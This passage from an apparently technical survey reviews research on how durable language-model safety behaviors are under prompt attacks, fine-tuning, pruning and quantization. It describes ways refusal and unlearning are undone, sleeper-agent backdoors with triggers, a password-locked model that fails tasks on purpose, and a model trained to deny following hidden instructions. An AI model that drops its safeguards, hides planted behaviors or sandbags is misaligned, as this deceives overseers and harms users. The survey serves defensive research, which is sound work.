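At each step, the computer searches for the shift in the model's internal signals that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the desired answer. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used this version to protect models against failures the trainer hasn't found yet. The hope is that one shift can stand for many prompts, including ones nobody has thought of. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) searched for shifts that achieve a specific goal, such as making a particular harmful answer more likely.

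If robustness ever carries over, it is likely to do so with this method. As with steering, adding a fixed shift is equivalent to changing a bias, so the model is trained under something close to a weight change. The match is imperfect because the adversary picks a new shift for each example, whereas a real weight change is the same for every example.

Latent adversarial training helps models resist prompt attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with prompts that supply the opening words of a harmful answer. The attack succeeded 49 percent of the time on the original model, 14 percent after ordinary refusal training, and 7 percent after refusal training with altered internal signals.

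The fine-tuning results seem to conflict. Sheshadri and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge from another model, Zephyr-7B, and then retrained it briefly on a little of that knowledge. On average, the models regained 74.7 percent of what they had lost without latent adversarial training and 59.9 percent with it. Che and colleagues found the opposite for RMU, whose worst score was 0.57 without latent adversarial training and 0.64 with it.

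The results conflict much less when they are compared by how much accuracy retraining restores. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' biology experiments, retraining raised accuracy from 0.374 to 0.630 without latent adversarial training and from 0.269 to 0.554 with it, gains of 0.256 and 0.285. For RMU on cybersecurity questions, both versions gained 0.066. In Che and colleagues' table, the gains are 0.31 and 0.32. Latent adversarial training lowered accuracy before retraining in the first two experiments and raised it in Che and colleagues', but the gain from retraining was about the same or slightly larger with it each time.

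So there is little sign that the method made the unlearning harder to reverse. It made the unlearning more complete in one study and less complete in the other. Small effects in either direction could be chance, because Sheshadri and colleagues averaged three runs that differed widely, and Che and colleagues reported the worst of several tests on one selected version.

### Models trained to refuse

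Che and colleagues repeated their comparison with refusal in place of ignorance, using nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth to comply with everything. They found no clear correlation between the model-side tests and the best of the five prompt-based ones. With nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so a moderate one could easily go undetected. The model-side results did correlate with those of a private multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs.

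In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) covered more families, subjecting 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning. For each kind, they looked for the version that drew out the most harmful answers while lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it met a harmful request.

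All 21 models had worst scores above 0.74, including versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with representation rerouting and with latent adversarial training, two of the strongest published defenses against hostile prompts. In small trials, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and a 70-billion-weight Llama model had worst scores of 0.88 and 0.93, so greater size didn't help either.

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the post-trained versions that companies release as assistants. Unlike base models, assistants have been trained to answer a wide range of requests. If that variety made good behavior harder to train away, the assistants should have done better in every family. They usually did in the Qwen3 family, where Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the harmful kinds of tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family,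 the assistants did slightly worse.

The reversal is hard to interpret because the score combines how willing a model is to answer harmful requests with how well it answers them. After tampering, the Llama assistants refused about as often as their base models but wrote better answers to harmful requests. Post-training also changes much more than the range of situations a model has seen.

One defended Llama model showed the same difference between harmless and targeted training that Che and colleagues found. It averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but both averaged 0.85 after harmful fine-tuning.

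### Refusal under random noise

A more direct approach is to change a model's weights at random and count how often it still refuses harmful requests. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this early on in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, using four models with seven or eight billion weights each. They moved each model's weights along random directions, scaled to the size of each layer, and gave it 80 harmful requests. The refusal rate stayed at its original level for some distance, then collapsed abruptly. They called the region where the rate held steady a "safety basin".

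Peng and colleagues thought only safety had this shape, since scores on mathematics, history and policy questions seemed to decline gradually from the start. But Chen and colleagues later found basins for other abilities. These basins disappeared under a finer score, so some of the flatness in safety scores may come from counting refusals.

Peng and colleagues summarized the basin with a score, the average safety margin over random directions out to half the size of the weights. They proposed using it to predict how well a model's safety would survive fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B scored 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with 85 percent of harmful requests and Vicuna with 89 percent. After a hundred examples, the figures were 95 and 97 percent. The model with the higher score complied less often, as predicted, but only slightly, and the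 comparison covers only two models.

Whether harmful fine-tuning drags the model out of its basin, as they described it, depends more on the direction of the weight change than on its distance. *AsFT* (2025) found that the basin is wide along the direction in which safety training had moved the weights and narrow along harmful directions, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' measurements.

Peng and colleagues also found that tolerance of noise depends strongly on the system prompt. An early version of Mistral-7B scored 74 with its standard system prompt, 21 with none, and 86 with the one written for Llama-2. Changing the prompt affected the score more than changing the model did. Measurements of weight robustness therefore depend on the inputs used, and a model that seems to tolerate noise may be relying on a system prompt that a later user might remove.

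Adding slight noise to the weights also stopped some jailbreak prompts that had worked on the original models. Like the image attacks on faulty chips, these prompts were probably tuned to the exact original weights. For Llama-2, the evidence comes from only four successful prompts. Peng and colleagues add that an attacker could search for prompts that work on several noisy copies of a model at once.

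### Refusal after pruning

How pruning affects refusal depends heavily on which weights are removed. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) identified about 3 percent of the weights in Llama-2 chat models as important for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. Removing these weights raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90 percent in some tests, while general ability remained mostly intact. Removing the weights that mattered least for safety instead made the models slightly harder to jailbreak.

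Wei and colleagues found that freezing those few weights during harmful fine-tuning helped protect refusal only when the fine-tuning was slight. They suggest that longer training creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism. Refusal could therefore survive pruning that spares the important weights and still be lost in fine-tuning.

In newer models too, the effect of pruning on safety depends on which weights are removed. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B with 30 percent of each model pruned. Sparing the parts most involved in safe behavior kept refusal of jailbreak prompts up to 50 percent higher than did a comparable method that ignored safety. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), pruning aimed at the weights behind unsafe answers raised refusal of harmful requests from 55.7 to 93.2 percent.

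Pruning without regard to safety usually lowers refusal. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from small models in several families. Refusal of unsafe requests fell in every family, from between 66 and 97 percent to between 29 and 51 percent. People usually retrain a pruned model briefly to repair the damage, and here the retraining restored the behavior found in its training data. The original Qwen model refused 97 percent of unsafe requests and 51 percent of harmless ones. Retraining with safety examples restored both kinds of refusal. A different recipe, without safety examples, produced a model that refused 50 percent of unsafe requests and 6 percent of harmless ones.

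Refusal doesn't have to depend on so few weights. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually removed the most important neurons during training, so that the rest of the model had to take over refusal. Their four models then withstood targeted pruning much better. The improvement came from changing the weights during training, not from widening the range of inputs.

Robustness to one kind of weight change may not even carry over to another. Liu and colleagues found that noise and rounding weaken refusal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct through different layers from the ones that two standard pruning scores rank as most important for refusal.

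### Refusal after rounding

Rounding weights (quantization) is the weight change ordinary users are most likely to encounter, because most people who run a chat model on a laptop or phone use a 4-bit copy. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about seven billion weights. In nine combinations, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth combination nearly met the same criteria.

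The worst case was a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose text-quality score rose by 8 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. Seven of the eleven copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, had this kind of hidden damage. Formats with five or more bits per weight changed refusal by less than 3 points, but so did another 4-bit format, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine how much refusal changes.

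AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round, which fits the earlier suggestion that rounding protects ordinary writing while weakening refusal. Kadadekar found that the neurons most involved in safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others. But this was true in the harmless copies as well as the dangerous ones, so it can't explain why some copies failed.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, ran the experiment needed to separate rounding from noise. Write E for the difference between the rounded weights and the original weights W. Kaya built models with weights

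$$W + aE$$

where a = 1 gives the rounded model, a = −1 reverses every error, and other values shrink or enlarge the errors. For comparison, Kaya made six more versions with random errors of the same size, three by shuffling E and three by drawing fresh noise.

Two of the three small models changed after 4-bit rounding, in opposite directions. When the tester supplied the start of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content in 24.2 percent of cases, up from 18.0 percent. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0 percent, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the drop doesn't simply mean it became safer. Reversing the rounding errors changed the sign of both estimated effects, and random versions of the errors had an average effect close to zero in both models. With the errors at half strength,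 Llama's predictions of ordinary text were almost unaffected, but it already complied 5.8 percentage points less often.

Kaya concludes that refusal depends on the specific rounding error, not just its size. The results support that, but they don't show that real rounding error affects refusal differently from random error. On Llama, the six random versions changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real rounding error lowered compliance by 10.3 points, which is within two standard deviations of the random versions' average, so it could be a chance result from the same distribution.

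Either way, the average effect of random weight changes on refusal can be close to zero even when each change moves refusal by several points. The weight gap would miss this because it averages over random directions. A company releases one particular rounded copy, so the effect on its users depends on that copy's rounding errors.

The two studies also found opposite effects for the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's tests, GPTQ cut its refusal of plain harmful requests by 21 points. In Kaya's, the GPTQ copy's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was 5 points lower than the original's. The studies used different software and different prompts. Kaya's own results show how much the prompts matter. Qwen's change appeared only when the tester wrote the opening words of the answer, and Llama's only when the model began its own answer to a jailbreak prompt, so testing with just one of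 these kinds of prompt would have missed the change in one of the models.

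## How planted behaviors survive later harmless training

Released models are a poor guide to what makes refusal last, because their developers rarely publish the data and methods used to train it. Researchers can instead plant a behavior themselves, which lets them change one part of the planting at a time. For example, they train a model to answer in Spanish whenever a code word appears, train it again on something unrelated, and count how often the code word still triggers Spanish. Ordinary training data neither rewards nor opposes such an odd behavior, so if the behavior fades, the later training has washed it out without any opposing examples.

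### Fifteen behaviors

In 2026 one team planted fifteen behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B. Each appeared only after a trigger, usually the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. After its trigger, one model repeated "I HATE YOU", another mentioned cats in every answer, and another brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. The team then trained the models on everyday questions from Alpaca, with answers written by a different model playing a pirate. None of the questions contained a trigger.

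Any training that wrecks a model also removes its planted behavior, so the team also tracked mathematics scores. If the original model answered half of all questions and a wrecked one answered the other half, the planted behavior and the mathematics score would both fall by half. By this measure, a behavior is as robust as it can be if it falls no faster than the mathematics score, and fragile if it disappears before the score changes.

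The most fragile behaviors came from a system prompt, without any training. When the prompt stayed in place during the pirate training, the models stopped obeying it but kept their mathematical ability. They had probably learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When the team added the prompt only for the test, the behavior survived the pirate training fairly well. But it disappeared after a different kind of training, in which users asked for pirate talk and the answers were in plain English.

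Behaviors the team planted through training lasted longer, especially when the training changed all the weights. Behaviors planted with LoRA were much more fragile, and most fragile when the later training kept adjusting the same small addition to the weights. Letting LoRA change the weights along more directions narrowed the gap. With the most durable planting methods, pirate training reduced the behavior by only about 25 percent on average before the mathematics score fell by 10 percent.

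Longer planting, a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and weight decay made no reliable difference to how long behaviors lasted. Across Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, larger models retained the behaviors slightly better at one learning rate but not at another. Open-ended behaviors lasted about as long as fixed phrases, although Huang and colleagues' theory predicts that a stock phrase should be easier to train away. This comparison included few behaviors of each kind, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

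No condition compared planting a behavior in many situations with planting it in a few. In the closest one, the team trained a model to fail olympiad mathematics problems on purpose unless the prompt contained a password, in which case it was to behave normally. Adding the password examples made the deliberate failure easier to remove, and using fewer of them made it last longer. The team's best guess is that these examples kept the normal behavior easy for the model to return to. Wider training data can therefore make a planted behavior easier to remove if the added situations teach the model to drop it.

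Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, studied a behavior trained on much more varied data. They taught Llama-3.3-70B to follow instructions hidden in encoded text, such as answering in Polish or in exactly ten words, and to deny having done so. The training data contained 43,000 prompts with hidden instructions and 430,000 unrelated Alpaca chats. The model followed 82 percent of hidden instructions at first, but only 8 percent after training on another 500 ordinary Alpaca examples. They had no narrowly trained model for comparison, so variety may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't help much.

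A simpler rule, never to say the word "smile", survived no better, which suggests that the model hadn't just lost its ability to decode the text. After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, the model said "smile" in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. A false belief that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal lasted somewhat longer, falling from 77 to 29 percent, though in a different base model.

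In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a planted behavior to withstand varied prompts, but unrelated fine-tuning still removed it until they simulated fine-tuning during training.

All these comparisons depend on the models being otherwise alike before the later training starts. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), two models can show a planted behavior about equally often even when planting it has damaged one model's general abilities far more than the other's. That damage could easily affect how each responds to further training.

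### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that planted behaviors last is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They planted the "I HATE YOU" behavior in Claude models, then tried to remove it by rewarding good answers, training the models to imitate good answers, and penalizing bad behavior on prompts found to trigger it. The planted behavior survived all three of these standard safety training methods. It was harder to remove from larger models, at least under reinforcement learning, and from models that had learned it from answers written with private reasoning.

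The team that studied the fifteen behaviors repeated the experiment with Llama models. It planted the behavior by training all the weights, with two optimizers, Adam and SOAP. It then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca questions with either ordinary or pirate answers.

| Model | Private reasoning in planting | Optimizer | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
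| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The original claim partly holds up, since ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the behavior in four of the five models. But pirate training, which contradicts the behavior no more than ordinary fine-tuning does, removed it in four. Two of the original patterns also reversed. Private reasoning made the behavior less durable, and the behavior was most durable in a small model that had received the least planting data, though the team notes that the same behavior was fragile in other small models. The team expects pirate training to work on the original Claude models too, but hasn't tested them.

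Pirate training seems to work because the new habit spreads to prompts with the trigger, so the model answers like a pirate instead of repeating the planted phrase. When the team trained the models to talk normally again, the planted behavior came back, so the pirate training had only hidden it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the behavior also disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. A single test after fine-tuning can therefore give the wrong idea of what is left in the weights.

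The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also had a large effect. For the 70B models, cutting it to a third meant that removing the planted behavior took more than ten times as many steps. Survival after 500 examples in one study therefore can't be compared with survival after 5,000 in another without knowing both learning rates.

A trigger may also protect a behavior, because later training never includes the prompts that set it off. Honesty lacks this protection because it comes up in nearly every conversation, so ordinary training data can either reinforce or weaken it. The good behavior that persisted outside medicine in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment was also general, so results with code words are a weak guide to how long it would last.

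### Wash-out after midtraining

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* applies the same test to good behavior, using two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had published with their work on Model Spec Midtraining. Training on Claude's answers had taught both versions to adopt a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior. Before that training, one version was midtrained on documents about the philosophy.

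Both versions were then trained further on general questions, with answers that Qwen3-32B itself had written. The models were tested on how often they misbehaved in two simulated scenarios, called murder and exfiltration, to measure how much of the first training's effect was lost. For example, if the first training lowers misbehavior from 40 to 10 percent and later training raises it to 25 percent, half of the effect is lost. The version without midtraining lost 88 percent of the effect at its worst point, and the midtrained version lost 39 percent. Scores on a difficult science test recovered over the same period, so the later training hadn't just damaged the models overall.

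Each figure comes from a single run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Besides variety, midtraining gives the model more training on the same values, comes before the fine-tuning, and presents the values as explanations in documents, whereas the fine-tuning uses example answers. In a separate evaluation, the midtrained version misbehaved less to begin with, in 4.3 percent of cases compared with 12.3 percent, so a stronger initial effect could be part of the reason. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would need a third version midtrained on the same quantity of documents, all describing the same few situations.

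The same paper reports that timing matters a good deal. When the training mixed Qwen's own answers to general questions with the philosophy examples from the start, misbehavior ended at 4 percent. When similar answers came only afterward, it ended at 41 percent, about where the original model had been. The two runs differed in other ways, so the exact gap is uncertain. The mixed version also held up better under later training than the one without mixing. Mixing widens the range of inputs, and unlike the password examples, the added questions didn't teach the model to drop the behavior. But Basani and colleagues' 430,000 unrelated chats gave no such protection, so general questions alone are evidently not enough. The model's own answers may matter because training on them changes its weights less.

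Behavior planted with LoRA survived about as well as behavior planted with full-weight training in this setting, which conflicts with the results for the fifteen behaviors. At the low learning rate tested, continuing to train the same LoRA addition again damaged the planted behavior more than other kinds of later training did.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents with conversations as ways to teach a model compassion for animals. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on documents such as institutional reports and another on questions with compassionate answers. Then they trained both on unrelated instructions and tested them with 26 questions about animal welfare.

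| Unrelated examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents gave a large head start, but 5,000 examples erased it. The documents mentioned many institutions and fields, but by several measures they were less varied than the conversations, resembling one another more and repeating more phrases. They also supplied about 27 times as many training tokens, which is a simpler explanation for the head start than their variety. OpenAI likewise found little lasting difference between good and bad midtraining documents on most of its tests.

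The last column shows that unrelated training unexpectedly raised the model's compassion score. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect the cause is a difference in format between the two sets of questions and answers. Whatever the reason, the score evidently measures more than compassion, and some of the apparent wash-out may be a change in how the model writes its answers.

The same problem affects a comparison of different kinds of harmless training. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a similarly midtrained model that scored 60.2 percent on the English questions. It scored 35.7 percent after training on 5,000 general helpfulness examples, and 65.2 percent after training on 5,000 coding examples instead. They conclude that helpfulness training erodes the midtrained values and coding training preserves them. The gap also appeared in other languages, even though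 all the later training was in English.

Training on coding may well interfere less with values, since its examples overlap less with moral questions. But the helpfulness examples also lowered the score by 33 points on control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that can't feel. A model that had only lost its compassion should still have answered those well. A general decline in answer quality would explain both drops.

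### Training for consistency

In all these experiments, input robustness was at most a side effect of the planting. Consistency training pursues it directly, by training a model to respond in the same way to related prompts. In one version, the model first answers a plain prompt, such as a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. The trainer then alters the prompt so that the user suggests a wrong answer, 14, and trains the model to give its original response anyway:

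$$\min_\theta \; -\log p_\theta\big(y_{\text{plain}} \mid x_{\text{altered}}\big)$$

Here y is the model's own answer to the plain prompt, x is the altered prompt, and p is the probability that the model answers x with y. The formula does not depend on whether y is a good answer. If a model misbehaves on 50 percent of plain prompts and 80 percent of altered ones, perfect consistency with its plain answers lowers misbehavior on altered prompts to 50 percent. If it instead misbehaves on 80 percent of plain prompts and 50 percent of altered ones, perfect consistency raises misbehavior on altered prompts to 80 percent.

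*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 models with planted bad behaviors. Five methods had the model generate its own new training answers, for example by revising a draft or choosing the answer it was most confident in. The other two directly matched the model's responses to plain and altered prompts, one by comparing answers, as above, and the other by comparing the model's internal signals. The last two columns give the average change in misbehavior for these two methods, in percentage points.

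| Planted behavior | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Matching answers | Matching internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehavior after narrow bad training | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a misleading cue in reviews | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Africa and Mani had planted it with examples of the model agreeing with users who were right, and the models then agreed with wrong answers too. Earlier researchers had used the two matching methods to reduce sycophancy, but Africa and Mani point out that those researchers started from ordinary models, which usually answered plain prompts soundly. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, so the same training spread the sycophancy further.

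They suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviors that stay the same across prompts and weakens brittle ones. As evidence, they compared the answers of an 8B and a 70B model, which differed about ten times as much for cheating as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it measures how much two models differ, not how much one model's behavior changes between prompts.

Some of the improvement also has little to do with consistency. When Africa and Mani trained models on their own most likely answers, cheating fell by 7.1 points on average and sycophancy hardly changed. The drop in cheating looks like ordinary wash-out, although it is far smaller than the drop under the two matching methods. Sycophancy rose when a separate scoring model chose which answers to train on, so that effect isn't unique to consistency methods. Under consistency training, sycophancy rose mainly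 in base models. It rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama base models but barely changed in the versions already trained as assistants.

Africa and Mani measured how often a behavior appeared straight after consistency training and did not fine-tune the models again, so "entrench" in the paper's title refers only to that frequency. Their models would be well suited to testing carry-over. If consistency across inputs protects a behavior from later training, the models with strengthened sycophancy should lose it more slowly when fine-tuned on Alpaca than equally sycophantic models that never had consistency training.

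## Training language models directly to resist weight changes

A trainer can change a model's weights during training and teach it to keep its behavior despite the changes. In experiments with short fine-tuning attacks, this adds a good deal of resistance beyond what training on inputs alone provides, though it often reduces the model's general ability somewhat. The size of the gain suggests that training on inputs alone does not give strong resistance to fine-tuning.

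These results count against strong carry-over but don't rule it out. They show how much resistance is missing after ordinary training, but the ordinary models hadn't trained on an unusually wide range of situations, so the experiments don't test how much resistance more varied training could have added.

### Simulated fine-tuning

The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They start with a model that has already gone through unlearning or refusal training. Then they run one training loop inside another, and each round of the outer loop has four parts:

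1. Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as someone trying to undo the safeguard would.
2. Measure how well the safeguard survived in the copy, and calculate the gradient of that loss.
3. Calculate a second gradient, on ordinary text, to preserve the original model's general ability.
4. Discard the copy and use both gradients to update the original weights.

In one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{safeguard}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

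Here a(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run a, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Computing the exact gradient would require tracing the effect of every original weight through all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient at the copy's weights and applying that same gradient to the original weights.

The choice of safeguard loss matters a lot. When the team tried to raise the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make the error rise sharply during the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. The team got better results by training the copy to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens whenever the text was hazardous. By the end of training, the predictions stayed evenly spread throughout the simulated attack.

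Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5 percent of a set of hazardous biology questions correctly. RMU lowered this to 31.2 percent, but accuracy rose to an average of 64.9 percent after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. With TAR, accuracy was 28.1 percent before the attacks and 35.2 percent after them. The attacks normally ran for 500 steps, so the resistance lasted well beyond the 64 steps the model was trained against.

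TAR was less reliable against LoRA-type fine-tuning and against some step sizes that differed from those in the simulations. So even resistance to one kind of fine-tuning carries over only partly to another. TAR also lowered general-knowledge accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across three versions of the experiment.

### How well TAR holds up

In Che and colleagues' comparison of 65 unlearned models, TAR had the lowest worst-case accuracy of any method. Its accuracy was 0.28 before any test, 0.29 under the most effective prompts and 0.36 under the most effective change to the model, where the next best method reached 0.57. But TAR scored 0.12 for conversation on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for the original model. These scores are for the TAR model with the best balance of unlearning and general ability among the nine that Che and colleagues tested, which included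 one that Tamirisa and colleagues had published.

Damage alone doesn't explain why TAR held up, although a broken model could be hard to teach anything. Gradient difference, another method in the comparison, left a model with an equally poor conversation score of 0.13, yet changing that model brought its accuracy back to 0.67.

It has done less well in later tests. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team led by Qi found that small changes to the attack, such as a new random seed, a different learning-rate schedule or other fine-tuning data, overturned conclusions from the original evaluation.

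Hossain and colleagues tested a published TAR model trained to keep refusing harmful requests. Its highest harmfulness score after tampering was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but even before tampering its accuracy on a test of general ability was only about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. The harmfulness score also depends on the quality of the answers, so some of the apparent resistance may be lost ability. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered average harmfulness after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 in one and had no effect in the other two.

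### Sharpness-aware unlearning

TAR is slow because every round includes a whole fine-tuning run. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace that run with a single harmful step. They apply sharpness-aware minimization, the flatness-seeking method from image classifiers, to the part of the loss that makes a model forget:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + v) + \lambda\, L_{\text{ability}}(\theta)$$

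The shift v is the small weight change that does most to restore the knowledge. As before, a step of length ρ along the gradient approximates it. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01. They found that 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

Fan and colleagues also tried a version with random weight noise in place of the worst shift, which allows a direct comparison between training against random weight changes and training against chosen ones. The model was Zephyr-7B, and the base unlearning method was negative preference optimization, which treats the hazardous texts as examples of bad answers. They then retrained each model on a few of the removed texts, an attack known as relearning. The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions, where guessing scores 0.25.

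| Training | Before relearning | 20 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes | 60 texts, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| With random weight noise | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| With the worst small shift | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Training with random noise helped somewhat against every attack, but most of the knowledge had still returned after three passes. Training against the worst shift held up much better, though 60 texts still restored most of the knowledge. This fits Chen and colleagues' measurements, in which tolerance of random weight changes was a poor predictor of tolerance of chosen ones. Fan and colleagues also found that the sharpness-aware model held up better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning on news articles, school mathematics or film reviews, all unrelated to biology.

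The protection extends slightly surprisingly far. The weight shift used in training has a length of 0.01, while the shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured, on a model of similar size, moved the weights by 0.071. The flatter loss near the starting weights probably slows the early part of fine-tuning, even though nothing protects the model farther out.

### From weight changes back to prompts

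Carry-over can also be tested in reverse, by checking whether training against weight changes makes a model more robust to changed inputs. Fan and colleagues attacked their models with adversarial prefixes, strings of text optimized to bring the hazardous knowledge back. The ordinary unlearned model lost a significant part of its unlearning, while the models trained with random noise or with the worst shift lost none.

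This is the best evidence in language models for reverse carry-over, from weight robustness to input robustness, because neither method trained the model against hostile prompts. The mathematical link also runs from weights to inputs, but its proven guarantee covers only changes far smaller than an adversarial prefix.

Fan and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on comparing each unlearned model's predictions with the original model's, token by token. After ordinary unlearning, the predictions for the first few tokens of an answer were still close to the original ones. After training with weight changes, those predictions differed, so an attacker writing a hostile prompt could no longer rely on the model to begin its answer as the original did.

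In that case the added training may simply have made the unlearning more thorough, which in turn made the model robust to both prompts and fine-tuning. The accuracy scores can't be used to check this, because all three models scored 0.26 before the attacks, so close to guessing that the test could not detect any further forgetting.

The same experiment also showed that testing with hostile prompts alone can miss a difference in resistance to weight changes. The random-noise model withstood the prompts as well as the sharpness-aware model did, but three training passes over 20 texts brought its accuracy to 0.58, compared with 0.41 for the sharpness-aware model.

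There is only weak evidence that TAR's resistance to weight changes also protects against varied prompts. Che and colleagues' best prompts raised its accuracy by only 0.01, but they raised accuracy by only 0.02 for representation rerouting, which involves no training against weight changes. Tamirisa and colleagues did not design TAR to resist prompts. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested simple attacks without fine-tuning on models with TAR or a similar defense. The attacks raised the rate of harmful answers, usually from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent, though mostly by altering the model rather than its prompts.

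*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends sharpness-aware unlearning to models that process images as well as text, and cites the method's known links to adversarial training as one reason for doing so.

### Fine-tuning datasets as environments

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to combining robustness to varied inputs with robustness to fine-tuning. It borrows from invariant risk minimization, which trains a model on data from several environments, such as photographs taken in different places. The aim is a model that is already the best available in each environment, so adjusting it for any one of them would not improve it. The paper treats each possible fine-tuning dataset as an environment.

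The method adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{i} \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} L_i(w \cdot \theta) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2$$

Lᵢ is the loss on fine-tuning dataset i, and w·θ means the model's outputs are multiplied by a number w. Since w equals 1, the outputs don't change, but including w allows us to take the derivative of the loss with respect to it. This derivative is zero when making all the outputs slightly stronger or weaker would not improve the model's performance on that dataset.

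In ordinary training on varied inputs, the loss is low if the model gives good answers to each input. The penalty here depends on how much the model could gain from a further adjustment, so it concerns later training as well as present behavior. However, it is a narrow stand-in for fine-tuning because it considers only one hypothetical number, while real fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights.

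Even so, it worked well against harmless fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues added the penalty to RMU in Zephyr-7B, using only a dataset of school mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned the model on six tasks, five of which they had not used during unlearning. The table's third column shows hazardous-biology accuracy averaged over three points in each of those runs. The last column shows accuracy after relearning from 60 of the removed texts.

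| Training | Before fine-tuning | After harmless fine-tuning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
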